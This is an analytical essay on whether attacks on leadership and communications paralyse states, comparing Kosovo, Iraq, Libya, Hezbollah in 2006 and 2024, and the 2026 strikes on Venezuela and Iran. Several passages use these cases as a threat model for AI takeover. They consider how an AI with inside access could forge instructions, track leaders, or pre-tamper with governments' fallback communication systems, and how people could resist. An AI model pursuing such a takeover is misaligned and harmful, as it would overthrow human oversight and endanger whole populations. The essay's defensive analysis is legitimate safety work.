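Four campaigns after the Gulf War show how seldom an attack on a government's ability to coordinate decided the outcome by itself.

| Campaign | Aim | Did coordination break down? | For how long? | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo 1999 | Make Serbia accept NATO's terms for Kosovo | No, the Serbian army withdrew in good order | Power cuts were temporary | Disputed: the threat of invasion, or the bombing of Serbia itself along with other pressure |
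| Iraq 2003 | Overthrow Saddam Hussein | Only partly from the opening strikes, then widely as ground troops advanced | The government never recovered, but armed resistance began within months | A ground invasion with close air support |
| Libya 2011 | Officially to protect civilians, in practice also to help remove Muammar Gaddafi | Partly, though the government fought on for months | The government never recovered, but nobody gained lasting control of the country | Rebel ground forces with NATO air support |
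| Ukraine 2022 (attack on Kyiv) | Seize the capital and replace the government | Only in places, including a hacked satellite network | Hours to weeks, while the national government kept working | Ukrainian resistance on the ground |

In Iraq and Libya, coordination did collapse, but ground forces did much of the fighting, so we can't credit the result to the attacks on leaders and communications. Kosovo is the best case for strategic bombing, since no invasion took place. Pape thinks Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian president, gave in because he expected an invasion. He points out that the Serbian army still had 47,000 soldiers when it left Kosovo, and that NATO had more than 35,000 near the border. Venable and Lukasik reply that Milošević became willing to negotiate only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia, which convinced him that it could and would destroy the country's infrastructure.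 On either account, Milošević weighed threats and ordered his army to withdraw, which a paralyzed leader could not have done, so Kosovo is a case of coercion.

### Whether anyone has really tried paralysis

Defenders of paralysis can say that these campaigns applied it poorly. Warden's plan depends on hitting the important nodes nearly all at once, but NATO began the Kosovo campaign with 51 targets and expected it to last three days. In 1991 a strike on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad killed hundreds of civilians. According to Air Force doctrine quoted by Just Security, this hampered attacks near the city center for the rest of the war, and attacking targets one after another reduces the shock. Planners may also have chosen the wrong nodes. Pape himself says that accurate weapons are useless without good intelligence, because they may destroy buildings that nobody is using.

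Some defenders of strategic paralysis think it worked in 1991. In *Warden Vs Pape*, Bence (2000), an Air Force major, argues that the air campaign blinded Saddam Hussein and paralyzed Iraq's leadership. But he admits that the Iraqi army showed no sign of retreating, and concludes that the coalition needed to attack the army as well. If he is right, paralyzing the leadership was not enough. The army in Kuwait only had to stay where it was, which it could do without new orders.

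Researchers could test one version of the defense, that campaigns were only half applied, by comparing how much of the planned target list each attacker hit in the first few days and checking whether the fuller attacks did better. The 2026 strikes on Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in a day and killed the country's supreme leader. They came much closer to full application than the Kosovo campaign did, and the government survived them.

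The effect of political restrictions is harder to isolate. Governments restrict bombing most when their aims are limited, and such wars differ from all-out ones in other ways, including how hard the target is willing to fight. The claim that a campaign hit the wrong nodes explains nothing if people make it only after a failure, since any failure would then count as proof. Planners could make the claim testable by writing down beforehand which nodes matter, which functions should stop when they fail, and for how long. Someone would then have to check whether orders stopped arriving, not just whether the buildings were gone. Without such records, it is fair to say that nobody has properly tested the strongest form of paralysis, which is a reason to be unsure about it but not evidence that it works.

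### What the sample can say about an AI

The attackers in these studies were human and usually made no secret of the conflict. They either came from outside the organization they attacked or were already fighting it openly. Pape excluded cases where one side had a near monopoly of force. He also excluded cases where the target might not have known that someone was threatening it, so his sample contains no attack that its victims mistook for a series of accidents.

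Past failures of strategic paralysis are evidence that an AI takeover would fail only if they were caused by the target's resilience. Many were caused by limits on the attacker. American planners could not find Saddam Hussein or the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in time, but an AI that already handled a government's messages and calendars might know where everyone was. NATO held back because its members' voters would not accept attacks on residential areas. An AI would not answer to voters, although one that still needed human labor would have its own reasons to limit the damage.

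Other kinds of failure carry over much better to an AI takeover. Deputies replace leaders, commanders act without new orders, and people find other ways to send a short message, whoever or whatever attacked them. An AI with inside access could interfere with some of this, for example by forging the deputy's instructions, so the failure rate from past campaigns is only a starting point. Bombing also tends to unite people behind their government, but that reaction depends on people knowing who the enemy is.

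The need for forces on the ground is probably the finding that applies best to AI takeover. In Iraq and Libya, the government fell when soldiers or rebels took its capital, and even then the winners struggled to control the country. Air forces could rely on an army to take and hold territory, but an AI would first have to recruit or build one.

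## Israel against Hezbollah: paralysis against a dispersed opponent

Hezbollah is a Lebanese Shia movement with its own army and political party, backed by Iran. Israel tried to disable it in 2006 and again in 2024. In 2006, Hezbollah fired rockets into Israel throughout 34 days of bombing. In 2024, it lost much of its communications network, its leader and most of its senior commanders within about two weeks. Because the attacker and the target were the same both times, comparing the two campaigns shows which conditions changed more clearly than comparing unrelated wars.

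### What Israel expected in 2006

Planners of effects-based operations choose targets for how their loss should change the enemy's behavior as a system, not for the damage itself. They might bomb a bridge because they expect the garrison beyond it to give up, and the attack fails if the garrison fights on. In *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a US Army history of the war, Matthews (2008) traces the approach to American air force doctrine and think tanks, and treats Warden's rings as part of the same body of thought. Its Israeli supporters came to believe that precise strikes on critical military systems could immobilize an enemy completely. They expected to need few ground troops because they would not have to destroy the enemy's army.

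Systemic operational design was a method for planning campaigns, developed by Brigadier General Shimon Naveh at a research institute he founded inside the Israeli military in 1995. Commanders were supposed to build a picture of the enemy and of their own forces, question that picture, and only then design a campaign. One general gave the example of an alley where the enemy expects soldiers to walk and sets traps. The general's troops treated the alley as forbidden and broke through the walls of the houses instead. Naveh said that the method was "not intended for ordinary mortals", and he took much of its vocabulary from French philosophy, architecture and psychology.

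The Israeli military drew on both ideas in a new doctrine. Dan Halutz, the first air force officer to become chief of the general staff, signed it three months before the war. Ron Tira, an air force campaign planner whom Matthews interviewed, said that many experienced officers did not understand more than half of its 170 pages. Field commanders knew how to carry out an order to occupy a hill, but they had no way to judge their progress when ordered to make the enemy "incoherent".

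The war began on 12 July 2006, when Hezbollah fighters crossed the border, killed three Israeli soldiers and captured two. Halutz proposed heavy strikes on Hezbollah's leaders and weapons and on "symbolic" Lebanese targets. He expected the strikes to drive Hezbollah out of southern Lebanon and make it disarm. The Israeli military already had two plans that combined a few days of bombing with preparations for a ground operation. According to *Learning from Lebanon* (Lambeth, 2012), Halutz used neither because he hoped to avoid casualties if bombing alone proved enough.

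These expectations mixed paralysis with coercion, so the war was only a partial test of paralysis. Strikes on headquarters were meant to stop Hezbollah from functioning, while strikes on Beirut's airport were meant to pressure the Lebanese government. Halutz later described a third purpose in an interview with Henriksen (2012, *A Misapplied and Overextended Example*), saying he wanted to "charge him a price" so that the enemy would think ten times before doing this again.

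### Thirty-four days of bombing

On the first day, Israeli aircraft destroyed Hezbollah's observation posts along the border and began bombing bridges. That night, forty fighter jets spent 34 minutes attacking Hezbollah's stores of medium-range rockets. Matthews reports that Halutz then told the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that all the long-range rockets were gone and "we've won the war". On 14 July, aircraft attacked Hezbollah's command complex in southern Beirut. They dropped forty bombs on the headquarters and home of its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, within a minute, but he survived, probably in a bunker too deep for the bombs to reach. By the end of the first week, the air force had attacked around 650 targets.

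The bombing worked well against weapons that Israel had located beforehand, which included most of the larger rockets. It did very little against the Katyushas, unguided short-range rockets that made up most of an arsenal of 12,000 or more. Hezbollah hid them in houses, storerooms and underground caches. Before each launch, lookouts checked for aircraft. One team then set up the launcher and left, another brought the rocket, and a third prepared it, often with a timer or remote control. The whole process was supposed to take less than 28 seconds, and many of the teams came by bicycle. Lambeth explains that a pilot looking through a targeting pod from 20,000 feet could hardly tell a launcher from its surroundings.

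Hezbollah had expected Israel to look for its centers of gravity and had organized itself to have none. Tira described its forces in the south as a network of autonomous cells that had little to do with each other. They had nearly 600 bunkers for weapons and ammunition, and no single commander knew where all of them were. Each unit could use only three, a main one and two reserves, so an Israeli interrogator could learn little from any one prisoner. About 3,000 reservists lived and kept their weapons in their home villages, so they could start fighting without transport or supplies. Boyd's advice to cut the connections between hubs was of little use against cells that had prepared to operate without those connections.

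Hezbollah also misled Israel about where its key nodes were. It dug decoy bunkers in view of Israeli drones while it built the real ones in secret. According to Alastair Crooke and Mark Perry, whom Matthews quotes, it turned some of Israel's agents and used them to send false information, so Israeli target lists included positions that did not exist.

But Hezbollah was not completely decentralized. Its commanders planned to keep firm control of the rocket units while giving the ground troops more freedom, and they had built an underground command system for sending orders to the front. The bombing may therefore have failed because fighters needed few orders, because their leaders could still reach them, or both.

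The number of rockets fired each day is the best available measure of whether Hezbollah stopped functioning, since its fighters had to move, hide and launch the rockets under attack. The Jerusalem Post published the Israeli military's daily counts for the first two weeks. Averages and ranges for the rest of the war come from the Jerusalem Center's *Hizballah's Rocket Campaign Against Northern Israel* (2006), by Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defense organization.

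| Dates in 2006 | Rockets per day |
|---|---|
| 13–19 July | 125, 103, 100, 47, 92, 136, 116 |
| 20–26 July | 34, 97, 129, 95, 83, 101, 151 |
| 27 July to about 1 August | No daily counts, but the average since 13 July was about 100 |
| About 1–7 August | About 200 on average, ranging from 160 to 215 |
| 8–12 August | Fewer, with a maximum of 160 |
| 13 August, the last full day | 250 |

The counts are approximate. For example, Finer and Cody's *230 Rockets Strike Northern Israel* (2006) reported more than 230 rockets on 2 August, above Rubin's range for that week. Israeli police counted 4,228 rocket impacts over the whole period, or about 130 a day.

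By any of these figures, Hezbollah was not paralyzed. Its rate of fire doubled after almost three weeks of bombing, and its heaviest fire came on the last full day. Israeli attacks pushed launchers out of the best positions for hitting Haifa and made the fire less accurate, but the Jerusalem Center found no serious effect on the rate. Israeli intelligence had concluded on 14 July that the campaign would not bring the attacks below 100 a day.

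Changes in the rate of rocket fire also suggest that Hezbollah's leaders could still reach their rocket units. Hezbollah fired relatively few rockets during the two days when Israel suspended most of its air strikes, then launched a barrage on 2 August. The units could have heard about the pause on the news and reacted separately. But Hezbollah also began to concentrate more rockets on single targets in August, which is easier to explain if somebody was coordinating the fire.

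The ground fighting shows how little direction Hezbollah's local units needed from their leaders. Israel began with raids meant to create a "consciousness of victory" among Israelis and a sense of defeat in Hezbollah. At Maroun al-Ras, a village near the border, soldiers from an elite unit expected "a tent and three Kalashnikovs", but found a hydraulic steel door leading to a network of tunnels. In the last days of the war, Israel sent larger forces toward the Litani River. As 24 tanks crossed a valley called Wadi al-Saluki, Hezbollah fighters hit 11 of them with antitank missiles. The attack required missiles, hiding places and a view of the road, but no instructions from Beirut.

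Command problems were much more visible on the Israeli side. An official investigation found that orders in one division sometimes changed every hour, and that a battalion stayed in the same place for days because its commander had no clear task. This was the division whose general had written his orders in the language of the new doctrine. Bad orders can paralyze an army that waits for detailed instructions, even if the enemy never disrupts its communications.

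### The argument over the causes

Matthews blamed the new doctrine for much of Israel's failure. It encouraged leaders to rely on air power, and its language confused the officers who had to carry it out. Matthews also blamed years of policing Palestinian areas, during which some tank crews hardly trained in their tanks.

In August 2008, General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, cited the war in guidance that criticized effects-based operations. The guidance, excerpted in INSS's *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, argues that the approach requires more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can have, and that nobody can accurately predict how complex systems such as leaderships and societies will react. This is a serious objection to any plan for paralysis, because the planner has to know both which node to hit and what people will do after they lose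 it.

Mattis also relied on the scholar Avi Kober, who gave the doctrine a smaller role. Kober listed nine causes of Israel's poor performance. One was misguided ideas about high-tech warfare. Others included sensitivity to casualties, the years of policing, poor generalship and inexperienced politicians.

Henriksen, a Norwegian air force officer, replied that Mattis had focused on a minor cause. If a government hasn't decided what it wants to achieve, no military concept will help it much. Giora Eiland, who had led Israel's National Security Council until shortly before the war, told Henriksen that ministers decided to start attacking and work out the rest later.

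Lambeth blames the war aims in particular. Olmert promised the unconditional return of the captured soldiers, which Nasrallah could prevent by keeping them, and the removal of Hezbollah's forces from southern Lebanon, which would have led to more deaths than Israelis were likely to accept. Lambeth rejects the idea that an airman imposed an air-only war on a reluctant army. Ground commanders did not want an invasion either, and Israeli forces fired about 173,000 artillery shells and rockets during the campaign.

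Olmert's government set up a commission of inquiry under a retired judge, Eliyahu Winograd, which published an interim report in April 2007 and a final one in January 2008. The commission found serious failings in strategic thinking, planning and military preparedness. It concluded that Olmert had decided hastily and without a detailed plan, that the defense minister, Amir Peretz, lacked the necessary knowledge, and that Halutz had responded impulsively. The way they made the decision left Israel with two coherent options: a short and painful blow from a distance, or a large ground operation to clear the south. The commission praised the air force, which it said had shown "exceptional capabilities".

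The commission therefore supports Henriksen and Lambeth on the main cause of the failure, but it doesn't clear the doctrine of blame. According to Matthews, the commission found that Halutz had not told ministers how poorly prepared the ground forces were. Haninah Levine, a researcher whom Matthews quotes, read the interim report as evidence that false confidence in advanced weapons had cut Halutz off from reality.

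Both sides of the debate depend on witnesses who had their own positions to defend. Matthews relied heavily on emails from Tira, who disliked the doctrine, and Mattis relied heavily on Matthews, so their agreement adds little evidence. Henriksen and Lambeth drew heavily on Halutz's own account of his decisions.

The best evidence about paralysis comes from an exercise that the Israeli military held a month before the war, which began with an imaginary kidnapping on the border. Lambeth reports that the head of the air force, Eliezer Shkedy, warned that air attacks would destroy about 3% of the Katyushas at best. Clearer war aims or more plainly worded orders would not have raised that figure. The rockets kept coming because Israel did not know where they were, and finding one cache did little to help it find the next. Israel's high hopes for bombing came partly from the doctrine, and Olmert's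 promises helped make the result look like a defeat.

The bombing may have worked better as a deterrent than as a way to paralyze Hezbollah. *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered* (Lambeth, 2012) notes that Nasrallah said he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers if he had known what would follow, and that the border was unusually quiet for years afterwards. But Hezbollah could still organize and receive supplies, so it used those years to rearm. By early 2009, it had as many as 40,000 short-range rockets, far more than before the war.

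### The pagers and the killing of Hezbollah's leaders in 2024

Hezbollah began firing across the border again in October 2023, in support of Hamas in Gaza. Over the following months, Israel killed one commander after another, and Hezbollah suspected that Israel was tracking them through their mobile phones. In February 2024, Nasrallah told fighters and their families to get rid of their phones. Pagers seemed safer because a simple pager only receives messages and does not reveal where its owner is. Hezbollah handed out thousands of pagers, all the same new model.

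Israeli intelligence had designed that model. It hid explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through intermediaries under the brand of a Taiwanese company. Starting about a decade earlier, it had also sold Hezbollah booby-trapped handheld radios, which it used to listen in before the attack.

On 17 September 2024, the pagers exploded across Lebanon at almost the same moment, and the radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000, many of whom lost fingers or eyes. On 20 September, an air strike killed Ibrahim Aqil, who led Hezbollah's elite force, along with other commanders at a meeting in Beirut. On 23 September, Israel attacked more than a thousand targets. On 27 September, it bombed Hezbollah's underground headquarters and killed Nasrallah, and about a week later it killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor.

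The attacks probably reinforced each other. People who no longer trust their devices have to send couriers or meet in person, and a meeting puts many of them in one place. An attack on communications can therefore also make leaders easier to find, though we can't be sure that Aqil's group met because they distrusted their devices.

How badly command broke down depends on the level of the organization.

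Hezbollah's local units kept fighting with little interruption. Israeli troops entered southern Lebanon at the start of October, and Hezbollah killed eight of them in a single day, less than a week after Nasrallah's death. As in 2006, fighters had weapons nearby, knew the ground, and could defend their villages without hearing from Beirut.

Hezbollah's **national command** seems to have been badly impaired for several weeks. Before the war, Israeli planners had feared thousands of rockets a day, but Hezbollah fired far fewer when it lost its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Israel had destroyed many launchers by then, so a lack of orders was not the only reason. By mid-October, Hezbollah was carrying out more effective attacks, including a drone strike that killed four soldiers at a training base south of Haifa. It named Nasrallah's deputy, Naim Qassem, as its new leader on 29 October. On 24 November,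 it fired about 250 rockets and other projectiles into Israel, roughly as many as on the last full day of the 2006 war.

The damage to Hezbollah's long-term strength lasted longer. Hezbollah had said that it would keep fighting until the war in Gaza stopped, but it accepted a ceasefire on 27 November while that war continued. Like Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo, this is evidence of coercion, not paralysis. Hezbollah lost its main supply route when the Syrian government fell the next month. It hardly responded when Israel went on bombing Lebanon in 2025, and it stayed out of Israel's war with Iran that June. Weakness, fear and Lebanese politics could each explain this restraint.

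In March 2026, after Israel and the United States had killed Iran's supreme leader, Hezbollah attacked Israel again with rockets and drones. Israel responded with heavy air strikes and another ground operation. Hezbollah had lost most of its senior commanders about eighteen months earlier, but it could still decide to enter a war and fight in it.

### What changed between the two wars

| Condition | 2006 | 2024 |
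|---|---|---|
| Knowing the key nodes | Good for headquarters and large rockets, poor for Katyushas and bunkers | Years of spying showed who the commanders were and often where they met |
| Reaching them | Bombs failed to reach Nasrallah | Members carried the explosives themselves, and bombs reached the underground headquarters |
| Disabling enough at once | Only the larger rockets | Thousands of devices in two days and most senior commanders in about two weeks |
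| Outpacing repair | Little needed repair | For several weeks at the top, hardly at all in the villages |
| Stopping joint action | No | Partly and temporarily |
| Consolidating | No | No |

The main change was that Hezbollah's members came to share a point of failure. In 2006, an Israeli success against one cell did little to the others, because they had different bunkers, weapons and hiding places. By 2024, thousands of members in different towns and units carried the same device from the same supplier. They were still geographically dispersed, but an attacker who had got inside the supply chain could injure them all with one signal. In trying to be careful, Hezbollah had created the opportunity for this common-cause failure by replacing phones, which it rightly distrusted, with a device that nobody had inspected well enough.

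People who fear an AI attack could make the same mistake. If governments decide that their ordinary networks are unsafe, they may all switch to the same emergency system, and an AI that had tampered with that system beforehand would benefit from their caution. Several backups from unrelated suppliers, including some that do not use computers, would be safer, even if they made communication slower.

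After the explosions, Hezbollah's members threw away their devices, so Israel had to exploit the confusion before they found other ways to communicate. Israel could do so because it had aircraft ready and already knew a great deal about the commanders. An AI with inside access might cause a similar shock, but it would need some other means of attacking people in the following weeks. Even with an air force and an army, Israel did not gain lasting control over Hezbollah.

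## Two heads of state removed: Venezuela and Iran compared

In early 2026 the United States removed the leaders of two hostile governments. On 3 January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. On 28 February, American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader of Iran, and many senior commanders. Neither state collapsed. Venezuela's government stayed in place and dealt with Washington, while Iran's kept fighting and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

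Both cases are useful for studying consolidation because the United States cared about what each government did afterwards, whereas Israel mainly wanted Hezbollah to stop.

### Venezuela after Maduro

The raid on Caracas disabled Venezuela's defenses only around the capital and for a few hours. Aircraft struck air defenses while helicopters brought in the soldiers who seized Maduro, and the United States then flew him to New York to face drug charges. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, and the state apparatus continued to work under her. President Donald Trump warned that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate.

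She mostly did. By September, Caracas and Washington were discussing elections together with energy agreements, while Caracas asked for an end to sanctions (Rodríguez Ángel, *Delcy Rodríguez y Estados Unidos abordan agenda electoral junto a acuerdos energéticos*, 2026). Trump and Rodríguez met for 15 minutes that month and discussed the need for elections without setting a date, though *La reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez asomó la posibilidad de unas elecciones* (Runrun.es, 2026) mentions 2027 or 2028 as possibilities. In October, Washington ruled out a vote for the time being because it would not be fair, according to *EE.UU. descarta que Venezuela celebre elecciones por el momento* (Euronews, 2026). In late November, the State Department welcomed a fourth round of talks and urged credible elections, but there was still no date (Mann, *US Wants Credible Vote From Venezuela Talks*, 2026).

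It is hard to tell how much control this amounts to. *Crecen las presiones por elecciones presidenciales tras ocho meses de gobierno tutelado* (Espinoza, 2026) describes a "gobierno tutelado", or government under guardianship. But *Delcy Rodríguez cede a agenda de EEUU, pero se reserva condiciones* (Nederr) reported in June that Rodríguez was giving way to the American agenda while keeping her own conditions for a political transition.

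The best test would be a case where the two governments wanted different things and Caracas gave up something important to comply. The delayed elections are a poor test, because the delay keeps Rodríguez in office and lets Washington keep a partner it already knows. Espinoza reports that campaigners for a timetable blamed both for the obstacles. According to Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026), Rodríguez told The New Yorker that she had never wished to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run.

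On 3 December, Trump wrote that "we won the war in Venezuela in one day" (CBS News, *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). The capture took about a day, but US influence over Venezuela has so far taken eleven months of threats, sanctions and bargaining, and Washington still has to maintain it.

### How Iran's command survived

Khamenei had prepared for his own death. About a week before the war, Israel Hayom (2026) relayed a New York Times report that he had named four layers of successors for every military and government post he personally filled. He had also told senior officials to name up to four replacements each and authorized a small circle of loyalists to make decisions if he died or lost contact.

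If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of killing each person in line for a post, the chance of killing the holder and one deputy is 64%, but the chance of killing the holder and four deputies is about 33%. That protection is lost if all five attend the same meeting. The opening strikes killed Khamenei in central Tehran alongside senior commanders, so his plan evidently did not keep the top people apart, although it did ensure that others knew they were next in line.

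The second, older preparation was a "mosaic defense." *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) describes how planners in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that protects Iran's ruling system, formalized it in 2005. They had watched American forces quickly defeat centrally commanded governments in Iraq and elsewhere. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026), the Guard reorganized itself into 31 separate commands, one for each province, each with its own intelligence, weapons and chain of command. Farzin Nadimi, a defense specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, explains that provincial commanders can make their own decisions when they lose touch with Tehran.

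The strikes disrupted some functions of Iranian command for longer than others. Iran began retaliating within hours. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran had once needed less than 12 hours to begin retaliating after losing top commanders, apparently in its 2025 war with Israel, and that the 2026 response came "even faster" (Business Today, 2026). Araghchi had reason to exaggerate, but Iran did fire large barrages at Israel, American bases and Gulf energy facilities in the first days.

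Coordination suffered for longer. On 1 March, Araghchi called strikes on Oman a mistake and said the military's units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones at an airport. Iran's armed forces chief denied responsibility for both incidents. Some of these attacks may have been deliberate, in which case the isolated units were a convenient excuse. If Araghchi was telling the truth, Tehran had poor control over its own strikes for at least several days.

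Replacing the leadership took longer still. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him in early March but then stayed out of sight. In late October he was still communicating only in writing, according to Naharnet's *Iran says supreme leader met with security chief over Hormuz* (2026). He did not formally appoint six of the top military commanders until 10 August, although some had already been doing their jobs for months, according to Iran International's *Khamenei fills six top military posts as key intelligence gaps persist* (2026). The JNS opinion article *Iran's new command structure is built for the long haul* takes the number and urgency of these appointments as evidence that the strikes had seriously disrupted the upper command. They probably had, but Iran was still able to fight a war under acting commanders before the appointments.

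Boyd advised attackers to cut the connections between an enemy's hubs, and Iran's provincial commands were close to the kind of hub he had in mind. For some days they were poorly connected, but they kept fighting, with worse aim and less effect. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that such units are harder to find and finish off but do less damage because they cannot concentrate their attacks. Standing orders therefore protected Iran's ability to keep firing much better than its ability to choose targets.

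### What 13,000 targets achieved

The air campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the day before a ceasefire, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East. Officials cited in Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* said more than 2,000 of the strikes hit command and control systems.

The strongest evidence of success is how quickly Iran's fire declined. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) presents launch data showing that missile and drone launches fell by about 90% in the first 100 hours and stayed low. In Lebanon in 2006, by contrast, Hezbollah's fire doubled after three weeks.

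Later intelligence made the decline look less permanent. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* gave a lower Israeli figure. In May, a US official gave much higher figures in a Washington Post report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026).

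| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | What they counted | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | US intelligence | Launchers, possibly including buried ones | About 50% |
| Early April | Israeli officials | Operational launchers, without buried ones | About 25% |
| Early May | A US official | Mobile launchers | About 75% |
| Early May | The same official | Missiles | About 70% |
| Early May | President Trump | Missiles | 18–19% |

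Buried launchers explain part of the disagreement. If a bomb collapses a tunnel entrance, the launcher inside can't fire until someone digs it out. By May, Iran had reopened almost all of its underground stores, repaired damaged missiles and assembled some new ones. It had also regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

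The bombing appears to have kept many weapons out of use without destroying them. In terms of the repair formula, the attackers kept the failure rate high for 38 days, then stopped, and within about a month people had restored much of what had failed. The estimates are too rough to show how much of the apparent recovery came from digging and how much from better counting. Iran may also have held missiles back, which would make the 90% decline a poor measure of what it could have fired.

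### The strait and the June memorandum

Iran's most effective weapon needed little coordination. *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, Breaking Defense, 2026) distinguishes two simultaneous air wars. In the war of destruction, American and Israeli aircraft flew above 20,000 feet and bombed Iran's air defenses, ships and factories almost at will. In the war of disruption, Iran used cheap drones and missiles at low altitude to make the strait too dangerous for commercial ships. Insurance for the passage collapsed, and hundreds of ships were stuck in the Gulf. The article argues that the United States won the first war, that the second decided the outcome, and that heavier bombing would not have changed this.

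The side that needs only an occasional hit has the advantage. If escorts stop each drone with an independent probability of 95%, sixty drones have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. In early December, American forces were intercepting about a dozen drones a day, so sixty is roughly five days' worth. Iranian launch crews who knew that ships were the target could launch each drone without a separate order from Tehran.

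Economic pressure did not resolve the conflict with Iran either. A week after the April ceasefire, Trump imposed a naval blockade on Iranian ports. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a confidential CIA analysis concluded that Iran could hold out for at least 90 to 120 days before facing more severe hardship.

On 17 June, Trump signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions on Iranian oil, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The United States said it lifted the blockade the next day, and tankers sailed through the strait, as The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported. Within two weeks the two sides were striking each other again, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026).

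The deal broke down in July over who controlled the strait. Reuters' *U.S. seeks Iranian pledge to free up Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Washington was still asking for a commitment that the memorandum had supposedly secured, while Mojtaba Khamenei promised vengeance for his father. A truce in August brought another pause but no settlement (Al-Monitor, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) reports that by mid-November the talks had stalled over a renewed American blockade and Iran's refusal to give way.

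At the start of December, the fighting was heavier than at any time since the summer. International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Iran had struck at least 15 commercial ships in two weeks. Iranian officials privately admitted they lacked the means to attack American warships and did not want to return to full-scale war. On 4 December, Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). Three days later, Iran's nuclear chief said Mojtaba Khamenei had not permitted nuclear talks (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran's Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei gives no permission for nuclear talks*).

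Iran's government has signed a memorandum, disputed its terms and held to a list of conditions for months, so it is not paralyzed. But the war of disruption has become less one-sided since Bremer and Grieco wrote. By December the United States had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying about two billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf. It has found a workable way to counter the drones, but the effort is expensive and has to continue.

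Dispersed people could also fight a war of disruption against an AI. If the AI had paralyzed every government but still relied on power lines, chip factories and shipping, it would have to protect all of them against small groups that needed to succeed only occasionally.

### Whether the strategy was sound

Several writers saw a coherent plan in the strikes. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Strategic Paralysis and Escalatory Spillover* (2026), written when the attackers had hit about 5,000 targets, calls the campaign a textbook application of Warden's rings. The attackers struck the leadership first, then energy, missile production, communications and ports. They struck Iran's forces mainly to protect American ships and bases. In April the Pentagon announced that the campaign had helped accomplish all of Trump's goals (Lopez, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces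 remain ready*, 2026).

A well-organized target list shows what the planners intended, but not whether their theory was right. The Al Jazeera Centre acknowledged this, warning that Iran might respond by decentralizing. Heinrichs's launch data are much better evidence, but they concern weapons rather than decisions. In April, Heinrichs also urged Washington to keep looking for a "cooperative interim government" in Iran, which implies that the strikes had not produced one.

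Stoil (2026), a historian at the US Army War College, argues that the killings caused temporary paralysis at most, and that Warden's order of attack should be reversed for a state like Iran. In a fragile state, people obey because of one leader or a few loyalists, so killing them may bring down the regime. Iran is what Stoil calls a robust repressive regime. It controls its population through the Guard, the police and the Basij (the Guard's volunteer street force), all of which are present in every city and rural district. These forces can suppress a protest without instructions from the capital. People know that, so they do not rise up when the leader dies, and the regime survives. Stoil concludes that attackers who want to topple the regime must begin with the outermost ring and wear down the local forces until people no longer fear them.

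Events since then fit the first half of this argument. American and Israeli leaders had hoped that Khamenei's death would bring the regime close to collapse, but four months later the regime gave him a state funeral (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *After 6 months of war, hardliners consolidate power in Iran* (Keath and Rising, 2026) reports no sign of new protests by late August, even though Iranians were struggling to afford basic food. In January, before the war, security forces had killed thousands of protesters. Mojtaba Khamenei has since put the Basij under Hossein Taeb, who led it during the 2009 crackdown.

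Stoil's remedy is untested and would be a huge undertaking. The Guard has around 150,000 troops and the Basij perhaps a million members, spread over 31 provinces. Bombing may also have discouraged protest in ways unrelated to the Basij, since few people demonstrate during air raids. Supporters of the campaign can reply that it stopped too soon, and Heinrichs wanted it to resume if Iran would not give up its nuclear program. Only another war could show whether these supporters or Stoil are right about what a longer campaign of the same kind would achieve.

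If Stoil is right that order in most countries depends on local officials and police who know what to do without being told, an AI that killed or isolated national leaders would not stop them from working. They could help organize resistance to the takeover, but they could also keep order for whoever controls the capital.

### What two cases can and cannot establish

| | Venezuela | Iran |
|---|---|---|
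| Whom the attack removed | The president | The supreme leader and many senior commanders |
| Who took over | The vice president | The leader's son, with acting commanders below him |
| Fighting | A few hours | 38 days of bombing, then repeated exchanges of strikes |
| What the successors did | Bargained while cooperating | Fought, then bargained while fighting |
| Outside influence in late 2026 | Considerable, with no date for elections | Little, despite a blockade |

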